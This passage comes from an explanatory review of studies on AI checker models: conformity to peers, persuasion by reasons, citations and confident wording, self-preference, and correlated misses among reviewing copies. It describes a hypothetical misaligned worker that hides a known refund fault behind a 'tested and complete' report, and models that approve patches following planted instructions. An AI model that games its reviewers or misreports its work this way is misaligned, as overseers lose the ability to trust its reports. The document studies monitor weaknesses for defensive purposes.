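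The instability figure applies to questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, so it is bound to be higher than for questions in general. It also depends on the wording of the request. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. On the MMLU-Pro questions, other models range from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

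Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that they ran no comparable control. Instability may have contributed to their results, but it can't be the only cause, because models that abandoned their answers switched so often to the option their peers had named.

In Hao and colleagues' raw counts, conformity did about as much good as harm, correcting 349 answers and introducing 295 new errors. But a copy can only adopt a right answer if a peer offers one, and in about half of the stable cases that began with a wrong answer, no peer did. They therefore compared only cases in which the copy could have improved or got worse, and adjusted for how many peers supported its first answer. Copies then took up a right answer about 33% of the time and a wrong one about 24% of the time. A checker would have the same limitation, because a worker that never mentions the refund routine can't correct the checker on that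 point, however readily the checker defers.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Some of Asch's students gave the group's answer while still believing their own. Researchers can look for the same thing in a model by comparing its final answer with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Shehata and Li did this in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) with three commercial models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

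The model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through computer logs. The prompt always contained a wrong code, offered as a preliminary guess. Some versions mentioned no one else. Others mentioned one auditor who would check the result but had expressed no view, or two, three or five auditors who had already agreed on the wrong code. Shehata and Li embedded the task in text from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, but the models didn't have to solve those problems.

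With the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 found the right code every time when there were no auditors and 97% of the time with one silent auditor. When two auditors had agreed on the wrong code, its accuracy fell to 23%. The wrong code was in the prompt all along, so the fall must come from the claim that others had endorsed it. Gemini's accuracy never dropped below 59% with any of the three texts, and Claude's hardly changed at all. (One silent auditor made little difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with text from ordinary conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.)

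A model from a different company then scored the working from 1 to 5 based on how many of the three facts it cited. With the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.94 without auditors and 3.40 with two. Shehata and Li convert the 3.40 to 0.68, compare it with the accuracy of 0.23, and conclude that the model often derived the right code and then reported the wrong one.

Two averages alone aren't enough to establish that, because the high scores might belong to the responses that were right. But GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code in 74% of these responses. Even if all the others had scored 5, the ones with the wrong code would still have averaged about 2.8, so many of them must have cited at least some of the facts that lead to the right code. It's unclear how often the model also drew the right conclusion from them before answering wrongly. The method also fails when a model doesn't write out its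 reasoning. With text from GAIA, a test for general assistants, GPT-5.4 scored 1.07 without auditors even though all its answers were right.

If this happens in code review, a checker could note that the refund routine still uses the old calculation and approve the change anyway. That would look like complicity, but the checker might have no aim of its own and approve the change only because someone had told it the matter was settled.

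### From a quiz to a review

Most checkers face one worker, so the first row of Hussain and Nielbo's table is the most relevant. Qu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues used six peers in the experiments described here, and Shehata and Li never tested a lone auditor who endorsed the wrong code. The models in Shehata and Li's study were also doing the work that the auditors would check, so the result may apply more to workers that give in to reviewers than to reviewers that give in to workers.

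A checker also has something to inspect, which should help it if conformity depends on what a model can verify. In the payment example, the checker can multiply $33.33 by three and see that the refund falls a cent short, so it is like a model answering a mathematics question. But if it can't run the tests, the claim that they passed is more like a date in SimpleQA, except that the checker has no memory to compare it with. A checker may therefore be easier to mislead about the tests than about the arithmetic in the same report.

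Hussain and Nielbo's set-up also resembles a review because the models read their peers' answers before forming their own view, as a reviewing copy does if it reads the worker's report before the code. The prompt with the peers' answers didn't include the answer the model had given alone, so the model wasn't withdrawing anything it had said in that conversation.

Scripted peers may be more or less persuasive than real ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, put ten copies of the same model in a team and let them read one another's reasoning over several rounds. In the worst combination of model and test, the peers' reasoning overturned 70% of answers that had been correct. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the result suggests that models also give up right answers when their peers are real. Copies that revised their answers alone did at least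 as well as the teams.

The harm conformity does in practice depends on how often the worker is wrong. In the quiz experiments the misleading peers are always wrong, whereas most workers are right most of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 100 out of 1,000 changes are defective, and that a checker working without the workers' reports would catch 60 of them. If it read the reports and gave up its correct verdicts at the one-peer rates, it would let through 7 to 26 of those 60. The reports would also prevent some false alarms about the 900 sound changes. Nobody has shown that the quiz rates apply to reviews, so the example only shows how large the effect would be if they did.

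These quiz experiments also can't show whether a checker would accept the report without opening the refund file, because the models saw every question and had to answer it.

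## What moves a checker: confidence, standing or reasons?

Confident wording may not help wrong work get past a checker. When Hussain and Nielbo varied how the scripted peers phrased their wrong answers, stressing certainty made the peers less persuasive. This contrasts with earlier research on language models, which, as Qu and colleagues summarise it, found that models follow peers who seem more confident.

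In each of three versions, four peers all gave the same wrong answer. Depending on the version, the peers stated the answer plainly, stressed how certain they were, or added a one-line reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models swapped for the peers' answer.

| How the peers put their wrong answer | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
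| With great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| With a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The drop from plain to certain appears on all three tests and in at least 21 of the 23 models. It is largest on SimpleQA, where models are least able to check an answer themselves. A reason added two or three points on MMLU and SimpleQA and made no difference on GPQA.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a reason as evidence and emphatic confidence as grounds for suspicion. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Each version had only one wording, and a different expression of certainty might have been more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo also tested certainty only when four peers agreed. Four assistants who all insist on an answer may look stranger than one who does, so a single emphatic worker could be more persuasive than these figures suggest.

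### Hesitant, plain and emphatic

Researchers and companies often use language models as judges that score answers or pick the better of two, which is close to a checker's job. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three such judges 500 pairs of answers. Each pair had a right answer rewritten in hesitant language and a wrong answer rewritten in assertive language. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Google's Gemma 4 and 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

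Judges accepted at most 8% of the confidently worded wrong answers, even though the right answers sounded unsure. But since the right answer was always the hesitant one, a judge that simply distrusted assertive language would have scored 100%. That habit would be a fault in a checker, because honest workers are sometimes certain for good reason.

The strongest evidence that an assertive tone sways models comes from conversations with users. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then had a simulated user reply with a different answer. That answer came from another model and was wrong about half the time. When the user casually asserted it without giving a reason, the models adopted it 84.5% of the time. When the user questioned the model's answer and offered the other one tentatively, the models adopted it 53.8% of the time.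 On questions the models had first answered correctly, the rates were 75.7% and 42.5%.

These findings are compatible if confidence helps only up to a point. Hesitation would weaken a claim, a flat statement would be the most persuasive, and insistence would make a model less likely to accept it. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared all three tones using the same models and questions. If it is right, a worker's report of "tested and complete" would gain little from a more emphatic tone.

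Kim and Khashabi's results also suggest that the request matters at least as much as the tone. In another version, the user gave the other answer without a reason and formally asked the model to assess it alongside its own earlier analysis. The models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the user flatly stated it, also without a reason. The tone and the request changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The lower figure is more relevant to a checker, which is normally asked to assess something.

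### Reasons persuade whether or not they are right

Kim and Khashabi varied how much reasoning the formal version of the reply included. The other model had written this reasoning while working out its answer, so nobody had designed it to deceive.

| What the reply contained | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| About half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
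| All of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |

Adding the full reasoning increased harmful changes by 29 points and helpful ones by 35. Good reasoning swayed the models slightly more than flawed reasoning did, but flawed reasoning still nearly tripled how often they gave up right answers.

The quality of an argument made some difference. For 319 of these exchanges, Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both sides' reasoning out of 25. On average, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the model's when the model switched, and 2.6 points lower when the model kept its answer. These differences had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so quality can explain only part of what happened. The scoring model could also have rated a plausible but wrong argument highly for the same reason that the first model accepted it.

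A stronger model's arguments are also more persuasive. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model make a final decision after reading the answers and rationales of five peers. Some peers had instructions to argue for a wrong option. The deciding model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when three peers were misleading copies of itself, and 22.6% when those three were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. On a test of whether a request calls for an external tool, the same change lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 28.0%.

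This result is better evidence for the influence of a well-made argument than of standing. Ko and colleagues call it the effect of perceived expertise, but the deciding model didn't know which models its peers were and could judge them only by what they wrote.

In some of these tests, copies were more persuasive than GPT-4o, a generally more capable model. Three misleading copies reduced Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 31.3%, while three misleading GPT-4o peers reduced it to 35.1%. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar gap, at 23.1% and 27.9%. Ko and colleagues suggest that a shared style or similar training makes an argument more convincing. But when the task was to choose the right tool, GPT-4o misled Qwen2.5 14B slightly more than Qwen's own copies did. With only one misleading peer, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was almost the same whether that peer was a copy (46.7%) or GPT-4o (46.5%), but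 four honest peers were also present.

### Length and style

A longer argument can also be more persuasive. Ko and colleagues varied the length of a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which a model answers questions about a short passage. Going from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by three or four percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions that the passage answers, but almost none on questions where the right response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

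It is hard to tell how much of this came from length itself, because three paragraphs have room for more arguments than one sentence, and Ko and colleagues' instructions allowed the misleading peers to make up support for their claims. Yin and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer longer answers, using pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b picked the right answer about 95% of the time, and Gemma 4 did so 76.4% of the time. A stronger judge can apparently ignore most padding when it can work out the answer.

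The results on rhetorical style are mixed. Ko and colleagues told three misleading peers to stress their own credibility, to argue logically, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the peers more persuasive to Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy sometimes rose slightly. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B in every group of subjects on MMLU-Pro. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to seven points when the passage left the answer open, but none had any effect when the passage stated the answer.

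Even the peers in the "neutral" condition had instructions to be assertive and persuasive, so these figures show only what a particular style adds to an already forceful argument. The experiment didn't compare forceful wording with plain wording, so it doesn't contradict Hussain and Nielbo.

### Titles, citations and claims of care

A worker's standing could also lead a checker to accept its output. Qu and colleagues tested this by giving one of their six scripted peers a senior job title. When the peers were divided, the title raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers agreed, the title added only two or three points, whether the peers were right or wrong. The title's effect was small compared with that of agreement among the peers.

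Qu and colleagues also varied the number of peers with titles from one to five. Over that range, models became about 30 points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. Because the peers without titles always backed the opposing answer, each added title also moved a vote from one side to the other. Much of the increase may come from this shift in votes, so the test with a single title is more informative about authority.

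Made-up citations and references to institutions had a much larger effect. Another of Yin and colleagues' tests added them to the wrong answer and left the right answer plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 only 51.0%, which is close to chance. All three judges were right more than 92% of the time in the test of confident wording, which drew its questions from the same collection, so difficult questions can't explain most of these errors.

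A citation may persuade so much better than an assertive tone because it looks like evidence. The judges in this test had only the text and couldn't look the citation up.

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. They either warned the judge about it in advance or had the judge review its own verdict for bias afterwards. With invented citations, the warning raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%, while the review raised them to 84.4% and 65.6%. Of Claude's 106 original mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In the reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

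The review worked better for other biases. Across seven types of bias and three judges, it improved results in 20 of 21 combinations. But in the citation test, every answer with a citation was wrong, so a judge could improve its score by rejecting any answer that had one. Yin and colleagues' results don't show whether a warned judge would still accept a right answer with genuine references.

A judge that scores one answer at a time may respond differently from one that compares two. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They added flattering or unflattering cues that left the facts and logic of the answers unchanged. The table shows how the average score changed for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.84 for the original answers.

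| What the cue concerned | Flattering version | Unflattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Earlier reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Scholarly references | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| How carefully the answer had been revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| The author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |

A note that the answer had been carefully revised was the only flattering cue that raised the score substantially. It is also the cue most like a worker's "tested and complete", because it describes how the work was done and gives the judge nothing to verify. Praise from earlier reviewers lowered the score. Unflattering cues generally had larger effects, so such cues may do more to get good work rejected than to get bad work accepted.

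Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model and was among the more easily influenced judges. Unflattering cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 on average, while flattering cues raised them by an average of only 0.02 across five types, including the note about revision. Xu and colleagues didn't test stated certainty as a separate type of cue.

Scholarly references barely affected Llama's scores, even though invented citations misled all of Yin and colleagues' judges. In Xu and colleagues' study, the judge scored one answer at a time, with a citation inserted, whereas Yin and colleagues' judges chose between an embellished wrong answer and a plain right one. A small preference for references can decide a close comparison without changing a score by a whole point. The two studies also used different models and citations, so the scoring method can be only part of the explanation.

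### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect of these cues inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. For answers whose scores a cue had clearly changed, the researchers compared the activations with and without the cue. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction, meaning that roughly the same combination of numbers rose and fell from answer to answer.

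They then changed the activations directly. Adding the direction for an unflattering cue while the judge scored an unmodified answer lowered the score, as if the cue had been there. Subtracting it while the judge scored an answer with the cue brought the score close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Using the direction for a different type of cue had less than half the effect of the matching direction but several times that of a random change, so the types seem to partly overlap.

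This shows that changing the activations in this direction is enough to change the score. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a judge's ordinary bias depends on the same direction. They ran these tests on three types of unflattering cue, so the results give little evidence of how a flattering account would raise a score.

The activations helped predict which scores a cue would lower. Given one score that the cue would lower and one that it would leave unchanged, a simple predictor using the activations identified which was which about 82% of the time on three benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to. A language model that read only the text was right about 63% of the time. A company could use such a predictor to send doubtful verdicts for a second look, but only if it had access to the judge's activations.

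### The speaker, the task and time to think

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from who appears to be speaking. Kim and Khashabi presented the same pairs of arguments in two ways. When the opposing argument came as a user's reply, the models abandoned 45.2% of their right answers. When both arguments appeared side by side and the model had to choose the more accurate one, they abandoned about 31%. They also corrected fewer of their wrong answers in the side-by-side format, about 56% instead of 66%, but the balance of helpful over harmful changes was better. All eight models except GPT-4o mini were easier to sway in the conversation.

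If an orchestrator pastes a worker's account into the checker's prompt, the checker reads it where a user's request would normally be. None of these studies tested whether this makes the account more persuasive. Unlike Kim and Khashabi's models, a checker with a fresh context also has no earlier answer to give up.

The task given to the checker also matters. Ko and colleagues told the deciding model to combine its peers' responses into a single conclusion and not to explain its answer, which encourages deference. Yin and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two answers, which makes it compare them. A reviewer can similarly be asked whether the worker's account is convincing or whether the code is correct, and results from one kind of task may not apply to the other.

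Emphatic wording did poorly both in Hussain and Nielbo's study, where models had to answer at once, and in Yin and colleagues' study, which left the judges' normal reasoning on. Time to reason therefore doesn't explain why certainty was so unpersuasive. Reasoning also doesn't fully protect a model from other influences. Ko and colleagues repeated their basic experiment with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. On BBQ questions about race whose answers were in the passage, its accuracy fell from 99.5% with five honest peers to 71.7% with five misleading ones.

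Reasoning before answering helped Hussain and Nielbo's models in subjects where they could work out the answer, such as mathematics and the physical sciences. The share of right answers they kept rose from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers they corrected rose from 62.9% to 72.5%. The peers in these comparisons stated their answers plainly, so the results don't show whether reasoning also makes a model better at rejecting a false reason.

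A checker can test a reason but not a tone of voice. If the worker in the payment example claims that refunds already use the new calculation, a checker can test that claim by opening the refund file, and will find the fault there. The models in these experiments had no files to open. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up would help a model more than reasoning alone, but they haven't tested this.

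## Are copies more lenient with their own work?

A reviewing copy might be too lenient with a worker because it overlooks errors it would have made itself, judges work that looks like its own less strictly, or believes another model because the two supposedly belong to the same group. Researchers often call all of this self-preference, but a change that removes one cause can leave the others in place.

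### Errors that both copies make

The clearest evidence on shared errors comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six small open-weight models questions about medical images, such as where in the body a finding is. Each model then judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given, in a fresh context and with a prompt that didn't reveal which model had given it. Because all of these answers were wrong, each acceptance among the 122,364 judgments was a false acceptance.

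Each of the six models accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of the other five. Jin and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio, adjusted for how readily each checker accepts answers from any model and how hard each model's errors are for any checker to spot. The adjusted ratios range from 2.32 to 8.53.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a checker would let through 40 of 100 defective changes that other models wrote. The odds of a defective change getting through are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. If the checker's own model wrote the changes and the odds ratio is 2.32, the odds rise to 1.55, and about 61 of the 100 get through. With a ratio of 8.53, about 85 do. In this invented example, a ratio of 8.53 therefore means slightly more than twice as many false acceptances, not eight and a half times as many.

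The comparison is imbalanced because a checker is shown its own wrong answers only on questions it has failed, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer. Jin and colleagues adjust for how readily each checker accepts answers to each question, which should remove much of this imbalance.

The obvious explanation is that the copies share a blind spot, so whatever led the model to misread the image the first time may mislead it again. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking models the same questions again without showing them their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Of the 1,503 second attempts that the researchers scored for correctness, only 8.3% were right.

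Blind spots may be only part of the explanation. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, checkers favoured their own right answers too, by an average of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for their wrong ones. The difference comes mainly from three of the six models. This preference needn't be favouritism, because a model that checks an answer by working out the question again will tend to agree with itself, whether the answer is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open and mention answer style as another possible cause.

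Other research suggests that models have little preference for their own output as such when they can't see who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports reproducing four well-known studies of self-preference and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judge's uncertainty. A model that finds a question hard is likely to answer it badly and then judge the answers badly too, so it can choose its own wrong answer without favoring its own work.

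*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on a task with no right or wrong answers, and so no errors to overlook. The models repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing whose they were. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied, the difference was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. The models therefore showed no leniency towards their own work on this task.

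The own-error effect probably isn't confined to medical images, though its size may vary. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and other subjects. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or from other models in its family. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. When a model checked another model's answers, it accepted more wrong ones the more similar the two models' solutions were.

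Part of this trend may arise simply because better models make errors that are harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 was worst at catching Gemini's errors and better at catching its own, so models don't always miss their own errors most.

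Lu and colleagues also noticed that newer models check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. The researchers suggest this is why a second check by the same model adds so little. The errors left in the finished answer are ones the model's own checking missed, and a reviewing copy has the same ability to find them.

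Repeating the review doesn't necessarily help either. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Most of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong after the last round, and the models still approved them.

### Work that appears in the checker's own turn

A checker can also be lenient with work it is able to judge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates an output more favourably when the output appears in one of the model's own turns in a conversation.

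In the main coding tests, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) and rated it under three conditions. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new context as part of the user's message. In the second, it appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The same model wrote and rated the patch each time, so a blind spot can't explain why the ratings differed.

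Khullar and colleagues tested ten models. Some patches were for problems from SWE-bench, whose tests show whether a patch works. Others had security flaws because the researchers planted harmful instructions in the code's comments and kept the cases in which the model followed them. The study also included computer tasks with phishing emails and malware pop-ups, and an email simulation in which the model could leak confidential documents.

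On the SWE-bench problems, the researchers measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. In the case they report in most detail, it did so about 99% of the time in a new context, 92% when the patch was in its previous turn, and 89% when it rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest on the patches a company would most want to check accurately.

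In one setting, the change of position also made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Across the computer-use tests, reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

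In the coding tests, a patch's position in the conversation wasn't enough on its own to produce much leniency. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patch in another model's previous turn, the second model's ratings separated good patches from bad ones about as well as in a new context. They infer that a model recognises its own work, though they don't know how. A company that tests its checker only on a fixed collection of other models' patches could therefore miss the checker's leniency towards its own work.

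The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of insecure code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

When the checker reviewed a patch in a new context, telling it who had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the checker as the author, named another model, or gave no author.

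Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear effect from such labels. In a second experiment, they paired a judge's own selection with one by another model that the judge had earlier rated about equally. They then presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale under the "own" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges showed this gap, but Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

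These results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 7-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points and lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. Labels may have a small effect on many kinds of judgment and a larger one on matters of taste.

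The context a reviewing copy starts from is important. A reviewer forked from the worker sees the worker's output in what looks like its own earlier turn, which is where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. A reviewer with a fresh context receives the same output in a message from someone else.

A fresh context doesn't always improve a review, however. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each review was scored on F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model hadn't made the planted errors itself, which might explain why staying in the same session did so little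 harm.

### Peers from the same group

A checker may also learn that the worker is a model of the same kind. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether this information affects conformity in 12 open-weight models. As in the quiz experiments with scripted peers, each model first answered a question correctly on its own. It then got the same question in a fresh context, along with answers from seven peers, who all gave the same wrong letter without reasons.

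When the prompt didn't mention groups, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The other prompts assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or a different one. The table shows how often the models then adopted the wrong answer.

| How the prompt divided the groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
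| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, peers from the model's own group raised conformity by about three points, and peers from the other group lowered it by nearly six. Both changes were statistically significant. People show a similar pattern, but with much larger effects. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the others belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8% when they didn't.

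The family labels are the most relevant to a reviewing copy. Peers from the same family raised conformity as much as peers from the same colour group did, but the result varied more between models and wasn't statistically significant. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. The main exception was a small Llama model that conformed 40.8% of the time without any labels and less with every kind of label. Without this model, the same-family effect is significant, but leaving out a model because of its results weakens the evidence.

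The drop from 13.3% to 6.9% for peers labelled as GPT models was significant, so this study is stronger evidence that models discount answers from another family than that they give extra weight to answers from their own.

Such discounting can also affect a peer that is right. When six peers from the model's own group gave the wrong answer and the seventh, from the other group, gave the right one, conformity rose to 21.4%, higher than when all seven peers were wrong. A correct peer from the model's own group made almost no difference.

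Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity without group labels fell to 6.7%. With labels, it averaged 8.1% for peers from the model's own group and 5.6% for peers from the other group, neither significantly different from 6.7%. Small but significant differences remained only for the colour groups. Reasoning may have helped more here than in Khullar and colleagues' study because a model that works out the answer to a quiz question has less reason to rely on its peers' answers.

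A single worker may have less influence than seven unanimous peers, and none of the prompts described the peers as exact copies of the model. A copy's influence may not depend on labels at all, since unlabelled copies misled some of Ko and colleagues' models more than GPT-4o did.

### What a fresh context and a hidden author leave in place

A fresh context largely removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, because the output no longer appears in the checker's own turn. A label identifying the author still has an effect if it is in the prompt, as it was for Soffer and colleagues' models, which were already working in a fresh context. Hiding the author removes that label but doesn't end conformity, since the models followed unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time.

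Neither measure removes the own-error effect. Jin and colleagues' checkers had a fresh context and no information about the author, and they still accepted more of their own errors. If an honest worker overlooks the refund routine in the payment example, a reviewing copy may overlook it too, even if it doesn't know who wrote the change. Jin and colleagues' checkers saw only the question, the image and the answer. A report that calls the change "tested and complete" could also make the reviewing copy defer to the worker, adding to the risk that it misses the same errors.

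A fault that a misaligned worker leaves in on purpose differs from an ordinary mistake because the worker knows about it. If the worker has noticed that refunds will fall a cent short and keeps this out of its report, the model can evidently recognise the problem, so the reviewing copy may find it too if it opens the right file. Jin and colleagues' results don't show whether the own-error effect extends to such faults, because the wrong answers in their study were ordinary mistakes.

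Khullar and colleagues' insecure patches most closely resemble a compromised worker's output, since the models wrote them by following instructions planted in the code. In at least one of those tests, the models were much less likely to approve a patch when they reviewed it in a new context. That is encouraging, but the checkers judged a patch, not a worker's persuasive account of it.

The same study also gives reason not to read every lenient approval as complicity. Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming, yet these models approved their own unsafe work more readily. If a fork of the worker approves an insecure change and a copy with a fresh context rejects it, where the output appears in each copy's context explains the difference at least as well as shared bad aims do, since both copies would have those aims.

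## Does adding more reviewers help?

A company that doubts a single reviewing copy can easily start two more, each with a fresh context, and accept a change only if all three approve it. If each copy misses a fifth of all defects, the three together will probably miss more than 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is the rate if their misses were independent, because a defect that one copy misses is more likely than most to get past the next.

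### Why the benefit runs out

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what repeated checks achieve when they tend to miss the same errors. Let *a* be the chance that one check passes a particular defect. Copies pick their words partly at random, so *a* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be 0.01 for a misspelt variable name and 0.7 for the forgotten refund routine. Han assumes that the checks of any one defect are independent of each other, so the chance that *k* checks all pass it is *a* multiplied by itself *k* times. The share of all defects that get through is the average of this figure:

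share passed after *k* checks = average of *a*^*k*

If *a* is 0.2 for every defect, three checks pass 0.8% of them. If *a* varies with the same average, more get through. For example, if *a* is 0 for half the defects and 0.4 for the other half, three checks pass 3.2% of them, four times as many.

A more realistic case is a Beta(1,4) distribution, in which most defects are easy to catch and a few are hard. Its density is 4(1 − *a*)³ and its mean is again 0.2. The average of *a*^*k* is 24 / ((*k*+1)(*k*+2)(*k*+3)(*k*+4)), which is 2.9% for three checks. In the third case, a true blind spot, 15% of defects always pass and the rest pass about 5.9% of the time, which also averages 20%.

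| Number of checks | Same chance for every defect | Chance varies, Beta(1,4) | 15% of defects always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 15.0% |

The columns differ because each check changes which defects are left. In the Beta(1,4) case, the first check mostly removes defects that are easy to catch. A defect that survives the first check has a 33% chance of surviving the second, and one that survives nine checks has a 71% chance of surviving the tenth. In the blind-spot case, 98% of the defects that survive two checks are ones that no copy will catch.

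The same limit applies to how much approvals should reassure anyone. Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 changes are sound and that copies always approve sound ones. The odds that a change is sound start at 9 to 1, and one approval raises them to 45 to 1 in all three cases. If every defect has the same chance of passing, a second approval raises them to 225 to 1. With the blind spot, even a thousand more approvals can't raise them above 60 to 1.

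Multiplying the miss rate of a single check by itself for each added check therefore underestimates how many errors remain. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% that multiplying gives.

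That correlation takes fairly few runs to estimate. A company can run the checker twice on each of a set of known errors and see how often the two verdicts match. The errors have to be the worker model's own, because those are the ones a copy is likely to share. Detecting a true blind spot takes many more runs. In Han's simulations, fifty verdicts per error distinguished errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but five barely did. Han has tried the method only on simulated data, and it covers ordinary mistakes, not faults that a worker leaves in on purpose.

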